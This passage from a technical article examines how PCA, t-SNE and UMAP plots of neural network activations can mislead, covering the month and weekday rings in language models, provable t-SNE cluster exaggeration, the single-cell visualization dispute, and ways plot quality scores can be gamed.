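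Carroll and colleagues point out that a random walk would also produce a turning point in the first two components. They treat theirs as meaningful only because it agrees with a separate measurement, the models' error on new rules. That error fell and then rose, and its minimum coincided with the turning point in the second component. The minimum came after about 2,600 of 150,000 training steps for a model trained on 16 rules, and after about 14,700 for one trained on 128. An artifact of the method would not be expected to track these minima. However, the shape of the curves did depend on when recordings were taken. Recordings at equal intervals gave a fairly different picture from recordings concentrated early in training. The two components also held only 27.5% of the variance.

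### Why months form a circle

The months of the year form a cycle, and their vectors in language models lie in calendar order on a closed ring, unlike the open arch in the plot of a random walk, which has two ends. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive this ring from how often words occur near each other.

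They begin with word embeddings, which are simple enough to solve exactly. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that words $i$ and $j$ occur close together, and $P_i$ the frequency of word $i$. The matrix

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

is positive for pairs that occur together more often than chance would predict. Earlier work had shown that embedding algorithms such as word2vec in effect compute the leading eigenvectors of $M$. A word's coordinate on each component is its entry in an eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue's size.

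Now suppose that how strongly two months co-occur depends only on the interval between them, so that March and May are related just as October and December are. Then $M_{ij} = c(j-i)$ for the twelve months, with intervals counted around the year. Each row of this table is the row above it shifted by one place, and mathematicians call such a matrix circulant. Multiply it by a cosine wave that fits $k$ whole cycles into the year:

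$$\sum_j c(j-i)\cos\frac{2\pi kj}{12} = \Big[\sum_{\Delta} c(\Delta)\cos\frac{2\pi k\Delta}{12}\Big]\cos\frac{2\pi ki}{12}.$$

Co-occurrence is the same for an interval forwards as for the same interval backwards, so $c(\Delta)=c(-\Delta)$ and the sine terms cancel. This leaves the cosine wave multiplied by the factor in brackets, so it is an eigenvector. A sine wave with the same $k$ is multiplied by the same factor, so the two have equal variance and plotting one against the other gives a circle. If co-occurrence falls off smoothly with the interval, the pair with $k=1$ has the largest factor, so it forms the first two components and the months go round the circle once. Pairs with larger $k$ go round more times and have smaller amplitudes. In three dimensions they bend the ring into a saddle.

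A range of years has a first and a last year, so its curve stays open. Karkada and colleagues found that the co-occurrence of two years falls off roughly exponentially with the gap between them. *A Horseshoe for Multidimensional Scaling* examines the same kind of matrix, with entries $\rho^{|i-j|}$, as a standard source of horseshoes. The years are therefore predicted to form an arch in two dimensions, and higher components add the "ripples" that other researchers had noticed in language models. The general outline of this arch is indistinguishable from that of a random walk's arch.

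The team tested the predictions on embeddings built from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and on activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Both gave a ring of months and a rippled curve of years. The theory correctly predicted the frequencies and relative sizes of the components, though usually not their absolute scale. Some of the deviations had identifiable causes. "May" sat off the ring because it is also a verb, and in the language model this distortion faded when the prompt made clear that the word was a month. The curve of years from Wikipedia has kinks at the two world wars, which PCA alone would not produce. So many articles discuss the wars that the relationship between two years no longer depends only on the interval between them.

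One experiment goes against a simple version of the theory. The paper's abstract describes it as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. More precisely, the team reset every month–month entry in the finished co-occurrence matrix to its chance value and left the months' associations with all other words intact. Embeddings of 1,000 dimensions still placed the months on a circle in the right order. The team attributes this to the thousands of other words that are seasonal. "Ski" occurs near "December" more than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse, so the order of the months can be recovered without direct links between them. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

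This makes it likely that the rings in language models also come from the statistics of text. But the team tested removal only on word embeddings. For Gemma, the evidence is that the prediction closely matches the plot. Nobody has retrained a language model on text without the seasonal pattern to see whether the ring disappears.

### Does the network use the circle?

A ring in a plot could be an artifact of PCA, an accurate picture of geometry that the network learned from its training data, or a structure that the network computes with. The last two can both be true, so evidence about the ring's origin doesn't settle whether the network uses it.

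The clearest case of a network using a circle is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Kitouni and colleagues describe small networks, first studied by Liu and colleagues in 2022, whose vectors for the numbers $0$ to $p-1$ lie on a circle in the first two principal components. The networks average the two input vectors. If $a$ and $b$ sit at angles $2\pi a/p$ and $2\pi b/p$, their midpoint lies on a line through the centre at angle $\pi(a+b)/p$. Increasing $a+b$ by $p$ turns this line by half a circle, which leaves it where it was, so the line gives the sum modulo $p$. With $p=7$, for example, the midpoint of 5 and 4 lies on the same line as the midpoint of 0 and 2, and both sums equal 2 modulo 7. To confirm that the network computes its answer from the midpoint, researchers fed it a grid of points from the plane and mapped its outputs. The outputs formed slices around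 the centre, labelled as this method requires.

Kitouni and colleagues looked for similar structure in networks trained to predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as binding energy, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. The number vectors formed a helix in their first three principal components. Phantom oscillations are expected in this setting because numbers have a natural order and nuclei with similar numbers have similar properties. The team gave two reasons for thinking that the helix was not a phantom oscillation.

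Their first reason was that a few components recovered most of the network's accuracy. This shows that the components carry useful information, but it is only weak evidence against a phantom. Binding energy varies mostly smoothly with the number of protons, so the slow waves that PCA produces from any smooth sequence would also approximate it.

The other reason, that the plots contain structure noise would not produce, is more convincing. The vectors for even and odd numbers of protons separate, which cannot happen along a slowly varying curve, and even and odd nuclei do differ in binding energy. If the helix has several turns, it also differs from a phantom, because a random walk's first three components trace a cubic curve, which can cross a plane at most three times and so cannot keep winding round an axis.

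The team also altered the helix to see how the predictions changed. Lengthening it shifted the predicted energies by a constant, and widening it sharpened their downward curve. They link these effects to two terms in the standard formula for binding energy. So the network's output does depend on the plotted coordinates. It is harder to judge how much the helix itself matters, because the team fitted it to the part of the plot that looked most like a helix.

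### Weekdays

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found rings of weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and inspected the PCA plots. The ring usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first reflected how strongly the group was active.

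The weekday ring is probably not an artifact of PCA. If this procedure drew rings from arbitrary data, they should have appeared throughout the 1,000 groups that Engels and colleagues examined in GPT-2, but the researchers were puzzled to find so few interpretable multi-dimensional features. They also scored how strongly each group's plotted coordinates depended on each other, since on a circle one coordinate limits the other to two values. Weekdays ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th.

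Models differ in whether they compute with their ring. Engels and colleagues tested models on 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 correctly and Mistral 7B answered 31. GPT-2 also has the ring, but it answered only 8 correctly, and guessing would give about 7. GPT-2's ring fits the account of Karkada and colleagues, in which text statistics produce the geometry whether or not the model can use it.

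In the two larger models, the team trained a probe to read a day's position on a circle from the first five components, replaced that position with another day's, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a question about the other day. The probe had five adjustable weights per coordinate and only seven days to place, so it could have arranged them roughly in a circle even if the activations didn't contain one. The team therefore repeated the test in Mistral with the plane from the SAE, and the effect was only slightly weaker. They also moved the activation to points all over the plane, and the model's answer depended mainly on the angle.

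These interventions show that Mistral and Llama read the day from the plane, but not that the models do arithmetic by adding angles. A model that identified which of seven sectors a point fell in, and then worked out the answer some other way, would respond identically. Feucht and colleagues take roughly this view in the title of a 2026 study, writing that Llama "uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts".

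### What class averages hide

Many of these plots show one point per day or month, each the average of many activations. An average can be precise even when the individual tokens are widely scattered. If tokens for "Monday" typically lie 0.65 from their centre, the average of 400 independent ones lies only about 0.03 from it. A plot of seven such averages shows a clear heptagon, but not whether individual tokens lie near the ring.

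Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured the scatter in Llama-3.1-8B with nearly 33,000 web page excerpts, each ending in a weekday. Tokens for the same day typically lay 0.65 ring radii from their centre, and the centres of neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart, so the clouds overlapped a great deal. Most of the scatter came from the preceding text, which moves all seven days together. When the team swapped the other six days into each excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven versions, the scatter fell to 0.23 and seven separate clusters appeared, with hardly anything between them.

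A smooth ring drawn through the averages would imply that the points between days mean something, perhaps times between Monday and Tuesday. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very early on Tuesday" moved the point towards Monday and "very late" moved it towards Wednesday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shifts but found them small, at most about 6 degrees when neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. When they moved Llama's activation halfway to the next day and had the model predict an hour, the prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction outside the ring's plane changed it by one to two hours, so Llama evidently represents the time of day somewhere other than on the weekday ring.

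When a sentence left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", its point moved towards the centre of the ring and stayed close to the line of one day or the other. These points did not fill the gaps either.

Gupta and colleagues then moved the activation around the ring in equal steps at layer 2. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Other researchers had reported smooth changes, but they had intervened close to the output, where Gupta and colleagues also saw a smoother response. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven discrete states that happen to be arranged in a circle. The sensitivity measurements are weaker evidence, since the day names themselves account for some of the pattern and researchers do not fully understand what low sensitivity indicates. Weekdays are also discrete to begin with,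 so colours or temperatures might behave differently. The team leaves those for later work.

Averaging can also make data look more one-dimensional than they are. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, averaged activations for each depth of nested brackets and found that one component captured over 90% of the variance. They warn that this describes only the averages, and individual tokens might not lie near any curve. As with massive activations, a single outlier among the averages can also produce such a high percentage, whether or not the model represents depth as a graded quantity. In one of their models, depth 0 points in its own direction while depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical.

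### Rings that follow the prompt

A prompt can change the order of a ring, which suggests that the ring doesn't come only from the statistics of training text. In *Context is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told models that the only valid order of the days was a scrambled one, starting, for example, with Wednesday and Monday. They averaged the activations for each day at the end of the prompt. In Gemma-31B, the distances between the averages had a correlation (RSA) of 0.87 with the scrambled order and −0.03 with the normal one. Of all 5,040 ways to arrange seven days, the scrambled order fitted best.

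A scrambled order appears nowhere in the training data, so co-occurrence cannot directly explain this ring. This does not refute Karkada and colleagues, because the activations at the day's own token still had the normal order, and the scrambled order emerged only towards the end of the sentence. The stored ring seems to be a starting point that large models can override. Smaller models often could not. Qwen-9B kept the normal ring, and Llama-8B did not form the new one.

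To check the shape without relying on a plot, David and Fomin used persistent homology, which looks for holes in a set of points. The method joins all pairs of points closer than some distance $r$, fills in every triangle whose three sides are present, and then increases $r$. For seven points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, a loop forms when neighbours connect at $r \approx 0.87$ and survives until the points farthest apart connect at $r \approx 1.95$. If the seven points are equidistant, all the connections appear at once and no loop forms. The calculation uses distances in the full space, so rotating the points or projecting them for a plot doesn't affect the result. They found one dominant loop when the prompt described the days as a cycle. When the prompt arranged the same seven days as a family tree, the loop was gone and the distances reflected each day's depth in the tree.

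This is good evidence that the projection did not create the ring. But the test used averages, so, like a plot of averages, it cannot distinguish seven tight clusters from a continuous band, because both would produce a loop.

David and Fomin also compared the geometry with behaviour, and report that a circular probe, the flatness of the ring, persistent homology and the model's answers all indicated the same structure. In a patching experiment, they replaced one day's activation with another's, and the large models answered with the day that followed the replacement in the scrambled order. The models therefore use the activations that form the ring. As with the weekday arithmetic, the experiment doesn't show whether the circular arrangement helps them find the next day or only reflects that they know it.

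## Clusters and distances in t-SNE and UMAP plots

PCA tends to bend an ordered set of points into a curve, while t-SNE and UMAP tend to pull points into separate clusters. These clusters often match groups in the data, but a wide gap between two clusters is a much less reliable sign of a big difference, which follows from the formulas behind t-SNE and UMAP.

### How t-SNE arranges the points

For each point $x_i$, t-SNE turns the distances to all other points into weights:

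$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

The weights around a point add up to 1 and fall off quickly with distance, at a rate that depends on the width $\sigma_i$, which differs from point to point. The analyst sets one number, the perplexity, and the algorithm adjusts every $\sigma_i$ until the entropy of the weights around $x_i$ equals the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity. A point that gave equal weight to 30 others and none to the rest would have a perplexity of 30, so the setting is roughly the number of neighbours with substantial weight. The algorithm then averages the two weights for each pair and divides by $n$, $P_{ij} = (P_{j|i}+P_{i|j})/2n$, so that the weights of all pairs add up to 1.

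The dots $y_i$ on the page get weights of their own, from a different formula:

$$Q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}}.$$

These weights have a heavy tail, meaning that they shrink slowly with distance. A Gaussian weight drops to 1% of its peak at about three widths, whereas $1/(1+d^2)$ reaches 1% at a distance of about ten. A pair at a moderate distance in the data must therefore be much farther apart on the page to get an equally small weight. This keeps dots from crowding together, since a plane has far less room than the original space, but it also widens the gaps between groups.

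Starting from some initial layout, t-SNE moves the dots step by step to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of weights:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{i\neq j} P_{ij}\log\frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}.$$

The sum weights each pair by $P_{ij}$. If two close neighbours with $P_{ij} = 0.01$ get $Q_{ij} = 0.001$, their term adds 0.023 to the sum. If two unrelated points with $P_{ij} = 0.001$ get $Q_{ij} = 0.01$, their term is slightly negative, and the only penalty is that less of the total $Q$ remains for other pairs. The sum therefore penalises separating neighbours more than placing unrelated points close together. It also has many local minima, so a different starting layout can lead to a different picture.

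UMAP begins with a graph that links each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours (15 by default). A link has weight $\exp(-(d_{ij}-r_i)/s_i)$, where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between points $x_i$ and $x_j$, $r_i$ is the distance from $x_i$ to its nearest neighbour, and $s_i$ is a width fitted to each point. The nearest neighbour always gets weight 1, however far away it is. UMAP then arranges the dots to minimize a cross-entropy that treats each pair separately, without requiring the weights to sum to 1. Linked dots attract each other, and randomly chosen pairs repel.

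### What a reader can take from the plot

t-SNE and UMAP preserve only some of each point's nearest neighbours. *Neural Dimensionality Reduction for Data Visualization* (Machado dos Reis, 2026) reports that in a t-SNE plot of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, about 44% of a point's nearest neighbours were also its nearest neighbours in the original data. The share was 41% for UMAP and 15% for Isomap, an older method.

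The size of a cluster in the plot is a poor guide to how spread out the group is in the original data. If two well-separated groups are identical except that one is ten times as wide, t-SNE draws them at about the same size. The widths $\sigma_i$ are also ten times as large in the wider group, so the weights between its points are the same as in the narrow group.

The gaps between clusters are no more informative. With $\sigma_i = 1$, t-SNE gives a point at distance 10 a Gaussian weight of about $10^{-22}$ and a point at distance 20 a weight of about $10^{-87}$. Both are so close to zero that the difference has no practical effect on how far away each group is drawn. UMAP's graph may have no links between groups this far apart.

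The axes of a t-SNE or UMAP plot have no meaning. In both methods, the positions of the dots affect the fit only through the distances between them, so the plot fits the data just as well if it is rotated or mirrored. Each axis of a PCA plot, by contrast, is a specific weighted sum of the original coordinates.

### One picture from strong and weak clusters

Crisp, widely separated islands in a t-SNE plot don't necessarily mean that the groups in the data are strongly separated, as Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2026) show in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. Adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves t-SNE's weights unchanged. Other researchers had noticed this invariance earlier, and it is the paper's main tool.

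Suppose a point has two neighbours at squared distances 1 and 4, so that one is twice as far away as the other. With $\sigma_i = 1$, their weights are proportional to $e^{-1/2}$ and $e^{-2}$, or 82% and 18% after normalization. Adding 100 to both squared distances makes the distances 10.05 and 10.20, and their ratio falls from 2 to about 1.015. But this multiplies each exponential by the same factor, $e^{-50}$, which cancels in the normalization, so the weights are still 82% and 18%. The same cancellation happens for any $\sigma_i$, so the search for the right width also ends at the same value.

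We can construct such data by giving each point a new axis of its own and moving it $\sqrt{50}$ along that axis. Any two points then differ by $\sqrt{50}$ on each of two new axes, which adds 100 to their squared distance.

Bergam and colleagues use the silhouette score to measure how strongly data cluster. For each point, let $a$ be the average distance to its own group and $b$ the average distance to the nearest other group. The score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, averaged over all points. It is close to 1 for tight, distant groups and 0 when there is no separation. If all distances within groups are 1 and all distances between groups are 2, the score is 0.5. Adding 100 to every squared distance lowers the score to about 0.015, but t-SNE can still draw exactly the same pictures.

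The general theorem applies to any dataset divided into groups of at least two points. For any fraction, however small, there is an "impostor" dataset with the same possible t-SNE layouts but only that fraction of the original's silhouette score. Bergam and colleagues built one from measurements of 2,638 blood cells, and its t-SNE plot was nearly indistinguishable from the original's. UMAP's plots of the real and impostor cells also looked alike, apart from the positions of the islands. Unlike t-SNE, UMAP isn't exactly invariant to adding a constant to every squared distance. But adding a constant to every unsquared distance leaves its weights unchanged, because it subtracts each point's distance to its nearest neighbour.

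Defenders of these plots can fairly reply that the impostor keeps the order of all distances, so each cell has the same nearest neighbours as before and the islands correctly show which cells are closest to each other. The invariance can even be useful, as Bergam and colleagues acknowledge. Independent noise in thousands of dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and this has little effect on t-SNE's output. A plot may therefore reveal a real but faint grouping that the raw distances obscure, though it doesn't show that the grouping is faint.

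The same invariance makes t-SNE unstable when all points are nearly equidistant. Any two plots that t-SNE can produce from $n$ points can come from two datasets whose squared distances differ by less than 1%, or by less than any smaller margin. Starting from 200 exactly equidistant points (a regular simplex), Bergam and colleagues made changes of at most 1% and obtained strikingly different plots. High-dimensional activations can be nearly equidistant too, as the shapeless map of the Wikipedia paragraphs in de Bodt and colleagues' review suggested. But Bergam and colleagues chose their changes deliberately, and random changes of the same size would not produce a plot chosen in advance.

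### A point in the middle and points far away

Adding one point to a dataset can remove the clusters from its t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two overlapping bell-shaped clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear clusters. They then added a "poison point" at the average of all the others. The clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot barely changed.

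This works because, in high dimensions, a typical point is closer to the centre of its cloud than to other points in the cloud. In 2000 dimensions, if each coordinate has standard deviation 1, it lies about $\sqrt{2000} \approx 45$ from the centre but about $\sqrt{4000} \approx 63$ from another point. The added point is therefore the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. It takes up much of their weight, leaving less for the neighbours that would have held each cluster together. A low perplexity makes this worse. A single poison point affected UMAP less, though several could change the shapes of its clusters considerably.

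A point near the average is not unusual in a dataset, but the experiment still describes a worst case. The team also tested BBC articles on five topics, using vectors of 1,024 numbers from the language model RoBERTa. It took 220 deliberately placed points among 2,225 articles to halve that plot's silhouette score.

t-SNE has the opposite effect on extreme outliers, which it places too close to the other points. The weights around every point add up to 1, even around a point with no real neighbours, so each point's total share of $P$ is at least $1/2n$. A dot placed very far from the others would have a share of $Q$ close to zero, and t-SNE would move it back to reduce the mismatch. Bergam and colleagues prove that, for any data, the gap between one dot and the rest of a large plot can be at most about 3.3 times the diameter of the rest. In practice, the gap rarely exceeded 0.2 times that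 diameter. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, of which 50 were fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the ordinary ones.

A few tokens with massive activations can stretch the scale of a PCA plot so much that all the other points are squeezed together. t-SNE would place those tokens close to the others, which keeps the rest of the data visible but doesn't show that some vectors were hundreds of times longer than the rest.

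### Neighbour patterns that do not fit

These failures belong to particular algorithms, but there is a limit to what a better algorithm could fix. Snoeck and colleagues proved that most neighbour patterns do not fit in a fixed number of dimensions, whatever method is used. Most of those patterns look like noise, but the team also studied two more realistic cases.

In one kind of neighbour pattern, each of the $n$ points has the same small number of neighbours. Nearly all such patterns need about $\log n/\log\log n$ dimensions, so no fixed number is enough as the data grow. In the other kind, the points fall into $k$ groups and are more likely to be neighbours within a group. The lower bound on the number of dimensions is then a mixture of $\log n$ and $\log k$, and it moves towards $\log k$ as the groups become more pronounced. This suggests that a two-dimensional plot may be able to show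 the groups even when it cannot preserve all the neighbour relations among individual points. But if non-neighbours must be clearly farther apart than neighbours, the bound stays at $\log n$ however pronounced the groups are.

The explicit bound for general spaces grows only logarithmically, so it is weak for ordinary numbers of points. With a single distance threshold between neighbours and non-neighbours, it rules out a plane only above about a million points. The bound for ordinary Euclidean space, about $n/15$, already rules one out at 37 points.

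### The dispute over cell maps

The sharpest arguments about these plots have come from biology, where researchers use them to map cells by the activity of thousands of genes. In a 2023 paper, "The specious art of single-cell genomics", Tara Chari and Lior Pachter argued that t-SNE and UMAP distort such data too badly to be reliable even for exploration. They also forced cell data into the outline of an elephant and reported that, by their measures, the elephant plot preserved distances about as well as the usual plots.

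Jan Lause, Philipp Berens and Dmitry Kobak replied in 2024 that those were the wrong measures. They agreed that the plots do not preserve high-dimensional distances, but when they scored how well each picture kept neighbours and cell types together, t-SNE and UMAP did far better than the elephant. Kobak and Berens had earlier published advice on improving t-SNE plots, such as using a high learning rate and computing similarities over a wider range of distances. Kobak also recommends starting from a PCA layout, which gives the large-scale arrangement some basis in the data.

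The defenders also have mathematical support. Several groups have proved that if the data consist of round, sufficiently well-separated clusters, t-SNE will show them. Bergam and colleagues cite these guarantees but stress that a clustered plot need not come from clustered data. They also cite experiments by Yang and colleagues in which t-SNE failed to separate the clusters in real, well-clustered datasets that did not meet the theorems' conditions.

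UMAP can show clusters in data that have none. Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, drew 100 points from a single bell-shaped distribution of three correlated variables, and UMAP split them into separate groups. He then repeated an analysis of human ancestry with public genetic data. UMAP placed African Americans and Puerto Ricans in two distinct clusters, with some members of each population in the other's cluster. PCA showed both populations spread out between the European and West African samples, with no clear break. The PCA result fits what historians and geneticists know about mixed ancestry, while the UMAP clusters suggest a boundary that does not exist. Irizarry still calls UMAP a powerful tool for exploration, but he objects to publishing its plots as results.

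The two sides therefore disagree more about how readers will interpret the plots than about what the methods do. *Assessing the utility of data visualizations based on dimensionality reduction*, a blog post by a computational biologist, takes a middle position. It treats every statement drawn from such a plot as a guess with some probability of being true, and argues that statements about clusters are true often enough to be useful, unlike statements about long distances. The biologist once defended a cell classification partly because the cells lay close to the expected type in a UMAP plot, and now wonders whether this was wishful thinking. The post proposes testing such statements directly by giving scientists plots of unfamiliar data, recording their conclusions, and counting how many are true.

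### Maps of what networks compute

Unlike biologists, neural network researchers can often check a guess from a plot by retraining the system. An early example is *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (2016), in which Rauber, Fadel and colleagues used t-SNE to plot the last hidden layer of networks trained to read house numbers from photographs. Each digit formed two clusters instead of one. When the researchers looked at the images, they found that one cluster held dark digits on light backgrounds and the other held light digits on dark backgrounds.

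That difference is irrelevant to reading a number, so the team replaced each photograph with an image of its edges and trained the networks again. A simple network's accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points from 77.38%, and a convolutional network's rose by 0.65 points from 93.76%. The double islands disappeared from the new plots. Other researchers already knew that adjusting the contrast of these images could help, but the plot showed why. The improvement in accuracy is much better evidence than the islands, because it doesn't depend on t-SNE.

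In the same study, Rauber and colleagues used the neighbourhood hit to measure how well a plot separates classes. It is the share of a dot's six nearest neighbours that belong to its own class. For handwritten digits, a trained network scored 98%, an untrained network with random weights scored 84%, and the raw images scored 89%. Anyone shown only the trained network's plot might credit training with clusters that were mostly present in the pixels. For the house numbers, however, the simple network's score rose from 21% before training to 67% after it, so the separation there did come from learning.

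In the plot of RoBERTa's representations of BBC articles, the five islands match the five topics. But articles on sport and politics also use different words, so the islands alone do not show how much of the separation comes from RoBERTa. The thin strands that UMAP and t-SNE revealed inside the digit clusters in *The Shape of Addition* may well be real, but because of the invariance to added distance, the plots cannot show whether the strands are far apart or barely distinguishable in the model's own space. If they are barely distinguishable, a later layer may be unable to use the difference.

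Researchers also map SAE latents, with one dot for each dictionary direction instead of one for each input. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) came with an interactive UMAP map of latents from Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers found latents for Alcatraz and the 1906 San Francisco earthquake near a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. They measured closeness by the cosine between directions in the full space, so this finding depends on whether the labels are right but not on the map, which is for browsing.

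### How analysts use the plots

Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers from the field that designs visual tools for data analysis. t-SNE appeared in 75 of them and UMAP in 31. The researchers sorted the uses into seven tasks and judged both methods suitable for three: finding a point's neighbours, finding clusters and finding outliers. They judged them unsuitable for comparing distances between points, distances between clusters, the density of clusters, or how far apart known classes are. Many papers used them for these four tasks anyway, including some published after well-known guides had warned against it. 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method.

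Many readers use a coloured plot of activations to judge how far apart known classes are. For example, they conclude from two distant clouds that a model clearly separates true from false statements. By Jeon and colleagues' criteria, t-SNE and UMAP can show how much the classes mix but exaggerate the distance between them.

Their approval of t-SNE and UMAP for finding outliers seems to contradict the proof by Bergam and colleagues. The approval rests mainly on a user study in which people found outliers more accurately with these methods than with PCA. The two results are compatible if the study's outliers were points that belonged to no cluster rather than points at an extreme distance, since a neighbour plot can show only the first kind. Either way, a plot without stray dots is poor evidence that the data have no outliers.

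The team also interviewed 12 researchers who use such plots. Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a picture with well-separated groups that was easy to interpret or pleasing to look at, and four of those eight did not understand what the settings did. Three used UMAP because they expected reviewers to object to anything less familiar. One said, "My advisor recommended UMAP, and I used it without verification". Eight specialists in these methods gave further explanations, including that t-SNE and UMAP software is easier to find and run than the alternatives, and that people may prefer pictures with clear clusters.

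These are small samples, and the review judged each use mainly by the method, since hardly any paper reported its settings. PCA and multidimensional scaling were often misused too, in about half of the papers that used them. The review did not cover interpretability research, so its percentages may not apply to it. But its subjects were visualization specialists, and there is little reason to expect people who mainly study networks to be more careful.

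### Checking a plot

The most direct way to check a plot's clusters is to look for them in the original space. The researcher with 300 true and false sentences could compute the silhouette score of the full vectors and compare it with the plot's score. If the score were 0.9 in the plot and 0.02 in the full space, the projection would have greatly enlarged the gap. Running a clustering algorithm on the full vectors is less decisive, because some algorithms use only the order of the distances. The impostor datasets keep that order, so these algorithms would find the same groups in them, and the analyst also has to look at how large the distances are.

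Repeated runs show how much of a picture depends on chance. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets. The results varied a great deal between datasets. In one set of points arranged in circles, even the number of apparent clusters changed from run to run. They suggest aligning the runs, taking the median position of each dot, and showing how far it moves.

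Agreement between runs can also be misleading. When Nylund and colleagues gave UMAP a sample from a single three-dimensional bell-shaped distribution, all 1,000 runs produced nearly the same picture, with dense and sparse patches that the distribution does not have. Each run had fitted the same random irregularities in the sample. When Irizarry drew a new sample from his distribution, he got a different plot. Rerunning the algorithm on the same data tests only the effect of the algorithm's own randomness. Testing the effect of the sample requires changing the data, for instance by leaving out some points or adding a little noise. In Nylund and colleagues' experiments, noise of 1% to 5% reduced the false patches with little effect on quality scores, but larger amounts blurred local detail.

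Varying the perplexity or the number of neighbours is a similar test, if the analyst reports all the plots and not just the most attractive one. Comparing methods also helps if they work on different principles.

When expected clusters fail to appear, the weights computed from the data may not link members of the same group, or the layout may not preserve those links. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) proposes separate precision and recall scores for the weights, so that an analyst can tell whether to fix the weights or the layout.

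### Quality scores and how to game them

Most other scores compare the plot with the data. Trustworthiness falls when points that are neighbours in the plot are not neighbours in the data, and continuity falls when neighbours in the data are separated in the plot. Both depend only on which points are near each other, so moving two clusters farther apart can leave the scores unchanged even though the separation looks more dramatic. *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots* (2026) introduces a "Gap Index" to measure distortion in the white space.

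Stress compares distances directly, but its value depends on the size of the plot, a problem that *How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence* (2025) addresses. Normalized stress is the sum of squared differences between data distances and plot distances, divided by the sum of squared data distances. If three points lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2, and a plot shows them in the right proportions but at twice the size, the distances 1, 1 and 2 become 2, 2 and 4, and the stress is (1 + 1 + 4)/(1 + 1 + 4) = 1. A plot that puts all three points on the same spot also has a stress of 1. The analyst can avoid this problem by first rescaling the plot to the size that minimizes its stress.

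Machado dos Reis tested how far a plot could depart from the data and still score well. He trained one neural network on a real plot to predict each dot's quality score from its position, then trained a second network to place the dots. For the first ten rounds, the second network was also trained to copy the real plot. After that, it could move the dots wherever the predicted score was higher. The results often looked like noise, so he applied a few steps of a standard method for drawing graphs, which gave them the shapes people expect.

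He ran 480 such experiments across six datasets, four projection methods and several target scores. When the procedure started from an Isomap plot of the MNIST digits, it raised trustworthiness from 0.76 to 0.91 while producing a picture with no meaningful structure. When it started from a t-SNE plot, it lowered trustworthiness only from 0.95 to 0.94. Some of the fake plots showed a ring or a dumbbell that has no counterpart in the digits. An analyst who tries dozens of settings and keeps the plot with the best score is unintentionally doing something similar on a small scale.

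A low score is still useful, because a plot that fails even these tests is a poor guide to the data. Using several scores together also makes cheating harder. In the fake made from the t-SNE plot, the share of true neighbours fell from 44% to 34%, and the neighbourhood hit from 0.86 to 0.68. Distance consistency, the share of dots that lie closest to the centre of their own class, fell most, from 0.80 to 0.52. But distance consistency and the neighbourhood hit both require class labels, which an analyst looking for unknown groups does not have.

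## Superposition and what a projection hides

Even a plot without the faults of t-SNE or UMAP will hide most of what a layer represents if the layer stores more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Each feature has its own direction, but the directions are not all perpendicular, so no set of perpendicular axes can give every feature its own axis.

### Storing more features than dimensions

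Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in networks small enough to draw. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. Each number is 0 with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to $m$ numbers, with $m<n$, and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

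Column $W_i$ is the direction that stores feature $i$. To read the feature back, the network takes the inner product of $h$ with $W_i$ and adds a bias $b_i$. The ReLU then turns any negative result into 0. Training minimizes the squared error, with more weight on the features the experimenters marked as important.

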